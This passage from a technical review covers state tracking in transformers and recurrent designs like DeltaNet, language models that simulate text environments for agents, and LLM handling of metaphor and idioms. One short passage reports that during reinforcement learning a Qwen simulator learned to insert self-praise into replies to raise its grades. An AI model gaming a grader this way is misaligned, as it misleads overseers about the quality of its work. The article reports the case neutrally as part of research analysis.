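The merging models generally handled longer sequences, and they began getting the parity and the arrangement wrong at the same length. Parity-first models began getting the arrangement wrong earlier but kept getting the parity right for longer. In another experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five mastered 25 moves, but only the two merging models could follow 50 without further training.

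Which method a model learned depended partly on chance. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and sometimes the order of the training examples alone made the difference. Pythia models tended to merge if they had already been trained on ordinary text and to compute parity first if they had not. Model size had little effect. Researchers who work out how one model tracks the cups therefore can't assume that another of the same design does it the same way.

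Researchers can, however, influence which method a model learns by first training it on another task. When Li, Guo and Andreas first trained models to predict only the parity, the models later used the parity-first method. Models that started from scratch always learned to merge if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where some symbols tended to occur together. Documents made of random symbols had no such effect. The researchers could also identify the method early in training, because parity-first models learned the parity for all 100 moves before they learned the arrangements.

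### Why the box task needs less

Li, Guo and Andreas describe the box task as a version of theirs, but only the box instructions name both the object that moves and its new place. Written that way, the last swap in the cups table would read "Put A in the middle and B on the right." If every swap were written like this, a reader could find A from the last sentence that mentions it. Naming the cups alone would not be enough, since "swap A with B" still leaves the reader to work out where B was. The box instructions also give the place, so a model can use the parallel lookup that Tang and colleagues found instead of merging all the moves.

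Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that transformers can often replace state tracking with retrieval, because the whole text remains available to them. They add that a model can keep a separate record for each object and update it independently. Swapping cups prevents independent updates, because where one cup goes depends on where the others are. This may be why the leading models in the November 2026 benchmark had trouble with long sequences of swaps.

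The cup models were also trained differently, because they had to output the arrangement after every move, which encouraged them to compute it at every position. The box task didn't require this of CodeLlama, so the absence of a running list there doesn't mean that transformers can't learn to keep one. The cup experiments also don't show that language models merge moves when they read a story, a question that Li, Guo and Andreas leave open.

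### Writing the arrangement down

A person who loses track of the cups can write down the row after each swap, and a language model can do the same. It writes "B A C" after the first swap, then reads this along with the second swap and writes "B C A". The model applies the transition function only once for each new row, however many swaps came before. The result from the last layer becomes text, which enters the first layer on the next pass, so more swaps don't require more layers. This is the main theoretical reason why chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, lets transformers solve problems they can't solve in a single pass.

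It also makes the state easy to inspect, since anyone can compare the written rows with the table. It requires at least one written row per move, though hybrid designs may reduce the amount of writing. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* compares how much writing transformers need with how much is enough for a hybrid, although its proof uses somewhat different forms of attention for the two.

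A model may not use what it has written down. In one example from Mozer and colleagues, a user asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number between 1 and 100. The model chose 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower", even though the number was still in the text available to it. This is a single anecdote, and they note that developers may have trained other models to avoid this failure.

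### Carrying the state forward

A recurrent network keeps its own record as it reads. It has a list of numbers for the current state s, and updates it with each new input x:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

This is the transition function from the crates example, with the input as the action. The network can use the same layers for the thousandth move as for the first. It is slow to train, however, because it must finish each step before starting the next, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once.

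State-space models, such as Mamba, seemed to offer both advantages. They update their state with a matrix A_t and a list of numbers b_t:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t

Because this update is linear, a computer can combine many steps in a tree during training. But in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved that common designs of this type are also limited to TC⁰. They pass a state from word to word, but they can't track five cups any better than a transformer can. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so they multiply each number in the state separately. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, whereas the order of swaps matters.

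DeltaNet is a related design with a different matrix, A = I − βkkᵀ. Here I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a list of numbers of length 1 in the geometric sense, and β determines the size of the change. The network computes k and β from the current word. Suppose that the state has two numbers, one per cup, and that k = (1, −1)/√2. The update is then

h₁′ = (1 − β/2) h₁ + (β/2) h₂

h₂′ = (β/2) h₁ + (1 − β/2) h₂

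The original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1. With β = 1, both numbers become their average, so the record of which cup was where is lost. With β = 2, the two numbers swap places. In 2025, Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed extending the range to 2, which allows the matrix to have negative eigenvalues. A shuffle of five cups can require up to four swaps, and a later design, DeltaProduct, can make several updates for each word.

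According to Mozer and colleagues, the extended DeltaNet can express more than a standard transformer and still trains in parallel. They report the same gain in state tracking for RWKV-7 and PaTH attention, two designs inspired by DeltaNet that are also competitive as language models. So the 2024 result holds for the designs it covered, but not for every linear recurrent model.

Mozer and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a transformer has to compute each update that depends on the previous state in a deeper layer, so it runs out of layers if the series of updates is long enough. The problem can start much earlier, because the shallow layers that process the next word can't use what a deep layer computed for the previous word.

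Their example is about Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first discussed footwear for a river bank. When it was then asked about a cash machine, it answered that Fred would very probably find one at the bank. In earlier experiments, Gemma 2 settled on the river meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers, and this delay led to errors on later words. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

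One popular remedy, the looped transformer, runs the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. But the state still moves to a deeper layer with each update, so looping only postpones the limit. Mozer and colleagues favour connections that carry information from deep layers back to shallow ones as the model reads. They consider written reasoning wasteful for things people track effortlessly, such as how two characters in a novel are related. That is a good argument about efficiency, but it doesn't show that models that write out their steps will fail at the task.

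They also argue that tracking every possible kind of state requires giving up fully parallel training. DeltaNet can avoid this for cups because any number of shuffles combine into one permutation, which a small matrix can represent. In a more complicated world, the combined effect of a thousand actions may have no short description, and simulating them one by one may be the only practical way to find the result. To reduce the amount of sequential computation in training, Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence later, or updating the state once per sentence instead of once per word.

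Researchers inspecting a recurrent network know where to look for its state, because everything the network carries forward must pass through the same set of numbers. Those numbers have no labels, so researchers would still need probes to read them. When a model instead writes "C A B" after the fourth swap, anyone can check its answer directly.

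## Text worlds in which a language model replaces the environment

A model that writes out the row of cups after each swap is already a small simulator, and someone else could choose the swaps. Researchers now build whole environments this way. An agent, a program that chooses actions to complete a task, types a command such as "open fridge 1". Normally a game or a website would carry out the command and return the result, but here a language model writes the result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this a text world model, meaning a transition function whose output is text.

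Building a realistic environment by hand can take experts months, and many real websites can't undo a purchase. If a language model simulates the environment instead, an agent can practise as often as its developers like, but the practice is only useful if the simulated replies are close enough to real ones.

### A pillow on an armchair

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example from ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. The agent has to put a pillow on an armchair. It goes to the bed, and the simulator replies that the bed has a book, a laptop and two pillows on it. The agent types "Take pillow 1", and the reply is "Nothing happens." The game accepts this command only if it also names the place, so the agent tries "take pillow 1 from bed 1" and gets the pillow. It then carries the pillow to the armchair and puts it down.

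A fine-tuned language model wrote every reply in place of the game, including the refusal. The real game also responds to a badly worded command with a refusal, so the simulator has to reproduce the game's parser as well as its executor.

### Turning on the tap

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, were the first to measure how well language models simulate text worlds. They modified 31 small text games about everyday and scientific tasks to also print the complete state, a list of every object and its properties. This gave them 76,369 examples, each with a state, an action and the next state. They gave GPT-4 the current state and the action, usually with the rules of the game, and asked it for the next state.

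In one example, a cup is in a sink and the player turns on the tap. The action directly changes only the sink, which is now on. The cup then fills because the sink is on. When these two kinds of change were tested separately, GPT-4 got up to 77.1% of the direct changes right, but at most 49.7% of the changes that the environment makes by itself. When it had to predict both in one step, it got at most 59.9% right. In this combined test, it often failed to update properties that it had updated correctly when simulating only the environment. Most of its errors involved arithmetic, common sense or science, such as working out a temperature.

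GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the benchmark still shows why an overall average can mislead. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model on the same games with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The model predicted 57.0% of all states correctly, but it was right on 73.6% of the states that stayed the same and only 33.1% of those that changed.

### Five environments and one strict score

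Li and colleagues tested how much training improves a model and whether the model can keep a whole run consistent. They had GPT-4o act as the agent in four environments, recording 40,000 runs each in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld and 70,000 in WebShop. For a fifth environment, StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing examples of single requests to online services. They then fine-tuned two small open models to predict the environment's replies.

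The main score for single steps is exact match. The simulator gets a real history and the agent's next action. Its prediction counts as correct only if the text is identical to the environment's real reply and the simulator correctly predicts whether the task is now complete.

| | What the model simulates | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
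|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | a household | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | simple science experiments | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | text adventures | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | an online shop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | replies from online services | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Claude had the best scores of the seven prompted models on most of these tests, but a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters beat it on all of them. The small model was trained on tens of thousands of runs in the game's own wording, which a prompted model has to guess, so its higher scores don't mean that it understood households better. GPT-5's results suggest how much knowing the wording matters. Without examples, it scored 13.1% on SciWorld, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 40.7%. With three examples, GPT-5 reached 49.4%. Three examples can't have taught it much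 science, so they probably helped mainly with the form of the reply.

The amount of training data a simulator needed depended on the environment. Accuracy in the household, science and adventure games stopped improving much after about 20,000 runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones. Accuracy in WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 runs, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 examples. The ALFWorld simulators worked with new layouts and new types of room, so they had not just memorised particular houses.

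### From one step to thirty

A high score for single steps can still leave many long runs with an error somewhere. If each prediction is right with probability p, and errors are independent of each other, the probability that all n predictions in a run are right is

P(no error in n steps) = pⁿ

The SciWorld simulator gets a single step right with probability p = 0.986, so a 30-step run would be free of errors with probability 0.986³⁰ ≈ 0.66. For the ALFWorld simulator, with p = 0.9987, the probability would be about 0.96. Wang and colleagues calculated in the same way that GPT-4, with p = 0.599, would get fewer than 1% of ten-step runs entirely right.

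The simulator's errors are unlikely to be independent. A thousand SciWorld runs of 30 steps contain 30,000 predictions, and at 98.6% accuracy about 420 of them would be wrong. Independent errors would affect about 345 runs. If the errors instead came in groups of six within a run, because some rooms or experiments are harder to simulate, they would affect only 70 runs and leave 93% free of errors. But accuracy could be lower in a rollout than in the single-step test. The test gives the simulator a real history for every prediction, whereas in a rollout it reads its own earlier replies, so one mistake can lead to others.

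An error also doesn't have to make the agent fail. The simulator might get the contents of a cabinet wrong when the agent has no use for anything in it, or the agent might look again and change its plan. Li and colleagues therefore measured success directly. They let an agent attempt a task in the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent in the real environment

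The table gives averages for seven agents, with the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator.

| | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

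The WebShop ratio is low, but much higher than the formula for independent errors predicts. In one example, buying a set of pyjamas takes seven actions, and with 79% accuracy at each step, only about 19% of such runs would be free of errors. Most of the trouble came from search results, which a simulator can hardly predict without the shop's catalogue. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

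The ratio has its own weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini completed only 7.7% of the ALFWorld tasks in the real game, and the same share in the simulator and on replay. This gives a ratio of 1.00, but an agent that nearly always fails is a weak test of the simulator. The ratio also compares totals, so it could be 1 even if the replayed actions succeeded at different tasks from those the agent can complete in the real environment.

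In TextWorld, the same agent succeeded at every task in the simulator, but only 69.4% of those runs worked in the real game. False successes like these are especially bad for training because the agent gets rewarded for actions that don't work.

Simulators were also less reliable with agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, which had produced the training runs. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49 when all the training runs came from GPT-4o and 0.81 when the same number came from four agents.

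The WebShop simulator was imperfect but still useful for checking purchases. Before buying, the agent used the simulator to predict whether the purchase would complete the task, and kept shopping if it predicted failure. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. Allowing more than two checks did not reliably help.

### The mug and the apple

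Exact match can be far too strict. When an agent examined a door in TextWorld, the real game replied "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the simulator described the door as well-built. The difference has no effect on the game, but the prediction counts as wrong, so Li and colleagues treat their TextWorld score as a lower limit.

A more lenient score, such as one based on shared words, can be worse. *MemWM* (2026) uses the example of a kitchen with a clean mug on the countertop and an apple inside a closed fridge. If a simulator swapped the mug and the apple, its description would contain exactly the same words as the correct one. It would get a perfect score, but an agent using it to find the apple would go to the wrong place.

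*MemWM* proposes extracting the facts from both descriptions and comparing them. One could split the kitchen description into five facts: the agent is in the kitchen, the mug is clean, the mug is on the countertop, the fridge is closed, and the apple is in the fridge. The swapped description gets three of the five right and would score 0.6. A correct description in different words would score 1. For the household and science games, a small language model extracts the facts, so the score depends on how accurately it extracts them. On WebShop, where a hand-written program extracts prices, product codes and options, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.81 after reinforcement learning. Training it with a memory of past rules and facts raised the score to 0.88.

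### What is in the closed cabinet?

None of these scores directly measures how well the simulator handles hidden state, which is anything that affects later replies but does not appear in the current one. When an agent opens a closed cabinet, for instance, the simulator has to write what is inside. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues solved this by giving the simulator information that the agent did not have. The simulator's instructions for one ALFWorld kitchen listed a mug in cabinet 3 and nothing in cabinet 4. The near-perfect ALFWorld score therefore shows that the model can keep track of a house when it is given the contents. It does not test whether the model can guess where objects are likely to be.

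The information given to a simulator can have gaps. In a published SciWorld example, the entries for the kitchen and the living room repeat the description of the bathroom, so the simulator would still have had to invent those rooms. StableToolBench's simulator had no such information. When an agent requested the bank codes for Japan, it returned a correctly formatted list of made-up banks and codes, such as 12345678.

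Some actions change the hidden state without any visible sign. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes report.txt. The terminal typically prints nothing, but if the agent tries to read the file many steps later, the correct reply is an error message. A simulator that only continues the transcript has to work out from the old command that the file is gone.

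Trace2Env keeps a separate written record of the state. A language model uses this record, along with rules and examples taken from recordings of the real environment, to propose a reply and a list of changes to the record. A conventional program checks the changes against the known rules and saves them only if they pass. Across nine environments, this method gave more accurate replies or more consistent runs than putting all the information into one prompt.

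Trace2Env treats anything missing from the record as unknown, whereas the programmer of the crates world assumed that a box without a description was empty. That assumption is reasonable for a short story about fruit, but a simulated computer will contain many files that nobody has mentioned yet. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) adds that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for any single prompt, so a fixed summary can leave out a fact that the next prediction needs.

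### Simulating phones, terminals and search engines

In June 2026, the Qwen team released two models, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), that simulate seven kinds of computer environment: terminals, software projects, search engines, tools that agents call through a standard protocol, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For phones, browsers and desktops, the models write a structured description of what is on the screen instead of producing an image.

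The team drew on more than ten million recorded interactions and trained the models in three stages:

1. The models learned to predict the environment's replies, along with texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Many replies merely repeat the agent's command, so the team left most of these out of the training signal.
2. The models learned to write out their reasoning before each reply, from about 7,000 selected examples.
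3. Reinforcement learning rewarded accurate replies. Grades from another language model made up nine tenths of the reward, and programs that checked specific results supplied the rest.

During the third stage, a model learned to praise itself in the replies, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". This raised its grades without improving the simulation. The team responded with stricter grading and relied on the checking programs, which praise could not influence.

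To evaluate the models, the team built a benchmark of 2,170 predictions from real runs. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real reply and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. To deal with the exact-match problem, the grading separates details a simulator could determine from those it couldn't. The simulator must exactly reproduce the contents of a file the agent has written, but an unmentioned software version or the time on the clock only has to be plausible.

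The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 54.7 for the Qwen model it was trained from. The smaller model improved from 47.7 to 56.4. An average of 58.7 corresponds to roughly three on the grader's five-point scale, not to 58.7% of predictions being correct. The lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, especially since training rewarded the Qwen models on the same five criteria. The improvement over the starting models is better evidence that the training worked. Every model scored lowest on search, where the best score was 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software projects.

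The team also used the simulator to train search agents in invented worlds, such as a 2029 smartphone market with phones that don't exist. The agents couldn't answer from memory, so they had to search. An agent trained this way improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on a test of real web searching. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same comparison, which covered the first 60 training steps.

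The team instructed the simulated search engine to leave complete answers out of its result summaries, so the agent learned to open the pages. A real search engine's summaries often contained enough information, and the agent trained on them opened fewer pages as training went on. Because a deliberate inaccuracy like this can make a simulator more useful for training, an agent's improvement is poor evidence that the simulator is accurate.

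Useful training depended on giving the simulator enough information. On a test of software tool use, an agent's score fell slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5, after training in a simulator that had no detailed instructions. When the simulator received detailed instructions about the hidden state and which difficulties to introduce, the score rose to 36.1.

### Programs as worlds with an exact answer

A kitchen can be described correctly in more than one way, but most simple programs have exactly one correct next state. The interpreter, the software that runs a program, can supply that state automatically. Meta used states from an interpreter to train its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model described in *CWM* (2025).

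The training data included recordings of more than 120 million Python functions. Each recording lists the lines in the order they ran, with the values of the local variables after each one. If a program sets eggs = 6 and then runs eggs = eggs − 2, the recording shows {"eggs": 6} after the first line and {"eggs": 4} after the second. The model learned to predict both the values and the next line to run. The next line corresponds to an action in a text game, which the agent would choose.

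On CruxEval, a set of short Python functions, 96.9% of the model's predicted states and 96.5% of its predicted lines matched the recordings exactly. It predicted the final output correctly for 88.0% of the functions. Ordinary written reasoning was correct for 94.3% but used more than twice as much text. When the recordings were added to a smaller model's training, its accuracy at directly predicting outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, so it learned something about running programs that it had not learned from code alone.

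Exact match can mislead even here when the model has to infer an input from an output, because many inputs can produce the same output. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that a version of the model, when asked to infer a function's input, gave the recorded input only 23.1% of the time, but 66.5% of its answers produced the right output.

Because the model writes down every state, people can find the first wrong one. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, used this to study the model's failures. Strings (text values) made up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani attributes this to how language models divide text into pieces. The model receives "-." as a single piece when it stands alone, but receives the same characters divided differently inside "a-.-.b", so it can fail to find them there.

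Rahmani also tested the model on shuffles of five variables, which is the five-cups problem written as a program. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. The written steps showed that the model had usually copied the next line of the program wrongly, then worked out the result of that wrong line. The final answers alone could not have distinguished this from losing track of the variables. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model still had the right arrangement after 128 shuffles in 90% of cases. If errors were independent, that would be about 99.9% accuracy per shuffle.

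The written states include all local variables, but Meta left out global variables and effects outside the program, so the deletion of report.txt would not appear.

### What a person can inspect

People can inspect a text world model's predictions without a probe. As *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* points out, they can read, edit and check the predicted text. If the real environment is available, they can also run the same action there and compare its output with the prediction. Rahmani's diagnosis shows how useful this inspection can be when the text includes the whole relevant state.

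Usually the text includes only what the agent would see. To inspect a closed cabinet, somebody could copy the transcript and enter a command to open the cabinet in the copy, leaving the original run unchanged. But the command may create the contents instead of revealing them. In the box task, the models mostly worked out what was in a box when asked about it. A simulator without a list of the cabinets' contents might likewise generate a mug when the cabinet is opened, and two copies of the same run could show different contents.

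People can edit the state by changing a word, but the edit may not have the intended effect. If somebody changes {"eggs": 4} to {"eggs": 5} in a predicted recording, the program above it still subtracts two from six. The model might continue with five eggs or go back to four. Trace2Env's separate record is an obvious place to make such an edit, but the system also uses the earlier transcript, which could contradict the edit.

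The rule that produced a reply is harder to find. The Qwen models write out their reasoning first, and in one example a reader can check the steps. A program called Node.js is missing, so a web server never started. A request to the server therefore returns nothing, and a tool that expects data receives an empty input and prints a particular error. Each step correctly describes how computers work. However, this reasoning explains one prediction and doesn't give a general rule for the next one. Its correctness also doesn't establish that the model arrived at its prediction that way.

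In the search simulations, the reasoning also contains information that the replies deliberately leave out. The simulator's instructions include the answer the agent is looking for, and in its reasoning the model checks that the search results don't reveal it. Someone who read only those results could not tell that the simulator had the answer from the start.

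## Metaphors and idioms inside language models

An agent in a text world types literal commands, such as "open fridge 1". Newspapers are full of sentences such as "the government stumbled", in which nobody is walking. Language models usually respond to these sensibly, but they could be doing so in several ways. It helps to separate four abilities:

- To spot the metaphor, a model has to notice that "stumbled" isn't about feet here.
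- To paraphrase it, the model might write that the government ran into difficulties.
- To infer what follows, it has to work out that the government had already begun something and may still succeed, but not that a minister has hurt a knee.
- To simulate the event, it has to represent the government's progress as a state, update it as the stumble unfolds, and predict later events from the result.

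Narayanan's KARMA could simulate the event but needed a person to identify the metaphor. Research on language models has mostly tested the first three abilities. None of them requires simulation, since a model could make even a correct inference by using a stored meaning of "stumble" or by comparing the event with similar ones.

### Spotting a metaphor without seeing the verb

In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to label English verbs as literal or metaphorical. They kept 30 verbs, including "break" and "rise", out of the training examples. The model scored 67.2 F1 on these verbs, compared with 50 for guessing. When they replaced the verb with a blank, the model scored 68.1. A classifier that saw only the verb scored 55.1.

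The model could label a verb as metaphorical or literal just as well without seeing it, if the verb was absent from the training examples. Almost any verb of bodily movement would be a metaphor in "the government ___ over its pension plan", so a model can label "stumbled" correctly without knowing what stumbling involves. Seeing the verb helped when it was in the training examples, where the score fell from 81.7 to 74.6 when the researchers hid the verb.

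Models can also find most metaphors by labelling nearly everything as metaphorical. In *SCIENCE IS EXPLORATION*, Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan (2024) gave OpenAI models a procedure that linguists use, which asks whether a word has a more basic meaning elsewhere. In sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, GPT-4o found 93.7% of the metaphorical uses but recognised only 54.2% of the literal ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 97.9% and 5.6%. Some of these errors may be disagreements about definitions, because the people who labelled the sentences had not used that procedure.

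Odd grammar seems to make models more likely to report a metaphor. In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced metaphorical verbs with related nouns, so that "appealed" in "The council appealed by case stated" became "complainant". GPT-4 reported a metaphor in 43.7% of the altered sentences, compared with 34.7% of the originals. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 28.7% to 46.4%.

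### Twenty words for "stumbled"

Ye and colleagues also tested whether models store literal equivalents for metaphorical words. They asked each of seven models for twenty literal replacements for a word, once with its sentence and once without. A pair of lists scored 100 if they shared a word, and otherwise the score depended on how similar their closest words were. Average scores ranged from 73 to 82. Even for the more novel metaphors, more than half of DeepSeek-R1's pairs of lists shared a word.

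This suggests that the models have stored associations that don't depend on the sentence. But two sets of twenty attempts can easily share one word. Ye and colleagues also point out that the context and the stored association may favour the same word. For example, "faltered" is a good replacement for "stumbled" whether or not the context mentions a government.

The multiple-choice test by Ye and colleagues is harder to interpret. In one question, models had to choose the meaning of "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue" from four options, only one of which was that the blanket does not keep the speaker warm. The seven models answered 46% to 52% of such questions correctly. Ye and colleagues call this near chance, although guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-4o scored only five points higher than a small Llama model on questions like this, which most readers would find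 easy, so the test may be at fault.

One model paraphrased "The monks had the honor of a lawyer", a joke about lawyers, as meaning that the monks had the privilege of legal representation. The paraphrase used a fact about lawyers that was true but irrelevant to the comparison.

### Does the conclusion follow, or just look similar?

Tests of inference usually give a model two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first. *MiQA* (2022), an early one by Narayanan, Iulia Comșa and Julian Eisenschlos, has 300 questions that contrast literal conclusions with metaphorical ones. For example, a model should not conclude from "I see what you mean" that the speaker is using their eyes.

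In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested seven open models on five such datasets. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 92.1% accuracy. They then had another language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, and accuracy fell to 85.9%, which suggests that metaphor was not the main difficulty.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this to the sentences in each pair having become less alike. In four of the datasets, the second sentence had mostly been made by changing a few words of the first, as in "Came the Spring with all its blunder" and "Came the Spring with all its splendor". They measured similarity by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. "Blunder" and "splendor" are four edits apart.

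| | Edit distance, metaphorical | Edit distance, literal | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 24 | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12 | 35 | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 24 | 37 | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 36 | 85.2% | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 108 | 90.5% | 88.6% |

The two datasets with the most similar sentences had the highest scores, and their scores fell most when rewriting made the sentences less similar. Sentence length followed the same pattern, since the literal versions were slightly longer. Meta4XNLI, the only dataset of naturally written text, is an exception, because its sentences are by far the longest and least similar, yet the model did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA.

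Some of the rewritten sentences were also wrong. One changed "She was Channel's muse for seven years" to say that she had worked as a model. The conclusion that she was Chanel's muse no longer followed, so Qwen was right to reject it, but the scoring counted its answer as an error. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that surface features affect scores more than metaphor does. This evidence is enough reason to distrust a high score on these tests, but it can't show how well the models understand metaphor.

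A test of simulation should ask about later events. *It's not Rocket Science* (2021) gave models stories containing idioms or similes and asked what happened next, but those models are long out of date. Recent results for leading models are scarce and come from a different kind of task. *M³R-Bench* (2026) tests metaphors that combine images and text. GPT-5.5 beat the much older GPT-4o on some measures and did worse on others. Part of the scoring depends on how closely the model's names for a metaphor's source and target match a reference answer, which may penalise good answers that use different words.

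### A direction for "metaphorical"

These tests all evaluate a model by its output. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) instead looked for metaphor in the activations of open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used very simple sentences, such as "The book is a puzzle" and "The welcome is warm". Their largest dataset consisted of adjectives from eight fields, including temperature and taste, used both literally ("warm coffee") and metaphorically ("warm welcome").

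The models labeled each sentence as literal or metaphorical. On nouns and the smaller set of adjectives, they were right 64.5% to 93.0% of the time. In a separate task, they judged whether a paraphrase was apt, for instance whether "The puzzle is rocket science" means that the puzzle is difficult, with an accuracy of 69.6% to 86.2%.

The researchers copied activations between a model's runs on pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" to find where it kept the information. As expected, copying them at the changed noun or at the end of the prompt had a large effect on the label. Copying them around the full stop after the sentence also had a large effect. Because the full stop is the same in both texts, its activations must have contained information from the earlier words.

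Li and colleagues then tried two ways of changing the activations h at this full stop. The simpler one uses the average activations for metaphorical sentences, μ_met, and for literal ones, μ_lit:

h′ = h + α(μ_met − μ_lit)

The number α sets the strength of the push. Reversing the sign pushes towards "literal". The other method changes only a small part of the activations, which the researchers found by training:

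h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀμ

R is a table with 16 or 32 columns, each a direction in the activations. RRᵀh is the part of h that lies along those directions. The formula replaces that part with the corresponding part of μ, the average for the desired label. Training adjusted R so that this swap would flip the label as often as possible. On new examples, the share of labels the swap flipped ranged from 64% in Llama 70B to 84% in Qwen 72B.

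A set of directions trained on all eight fields usually worked better than one trained on a single field, which suggests that the models represent metaphor in general and not only, say, metaphors of taste. But the general set also had more training examples. When the researchers removed this advantage for one model, Gemma 9B, the general set was still clearly better in five fields, about equal in one, and worse in two, light and temperature.

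The next table gives results for the simpler method on adjectives from eight fields. For the last two columns, models had to explain an adjective in their own words, and the researchers changed the activations by five times as much at every step.

| | Correct labels before steering | Wrong labels corrected | Literal explanations made metaphorical | Metaphorical explanations made literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
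| Gemma 2 9B | 88% | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 54% | 44% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 57% | 34% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 64% | 52% | 28% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 83% | 72% | 38% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 62% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91% | 88% | 29% | 8% |

The smaller set of directions corrected more labels in four of the seven models but was less effective at making explanations metaphorical in six. Researchers can correct a label this way only if they know the right answer, because they have to choose which way to push. Another language model judged the explanations and agreed with one of the researchers on 79 of 100.

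Llama 8B normally explained the "icy" in "icy pavement" as extremely cold and slippery. After steering, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly", and it described a clear broth as "transparent and easy to understand". Steering seems to have brought up the adjective's usual figurative sense, whether or not that sense suited the noun. This looks more like switching between two known meanings of a word than working out how an unfriendly pavement would behave.

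### The missing verbs

Li and colleagues also started with a dataset of verbs, but they dropped it because the models did too poorly on it for these methods to be useful. This is a serious gap for simulation research because an executor has to run changes, and "the government stumbled" describes a change, while "the welcome is warm" describes a property. Even perfect control over whether "stumbled" is metaphorical would not reveal what the stumble did to the government.

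The failure on verbs may have been specific to that dataset. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (Leto, Das and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, to find verb metaphors such as taxes that "burden" the middle class. The model scored 81.6 F1 on about 10,000 examples from an existing dataset, but only 64.2 on a sample of newly labelled tweets. The lower score may be more reliable, since the older examples could have been in the model's training data.

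The same model wrote out what each metaphor implied and identified the kind of physical experience behind the verb, such as force for "burden". Two annotators rated this output 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5 on average, depending on the topic. This is closer to what KARMA did, but a model can write that a burden involves force without simulating what the force does to anyone.

### Two routes for "kick the bucket"

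Idioms are the clearest case for stored meanings, because nobody could work out that "kick the bucket" means "die" by simulating a kick. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 245 idioms that also make sense literally, mainly in a Llama model with one billion parameters.

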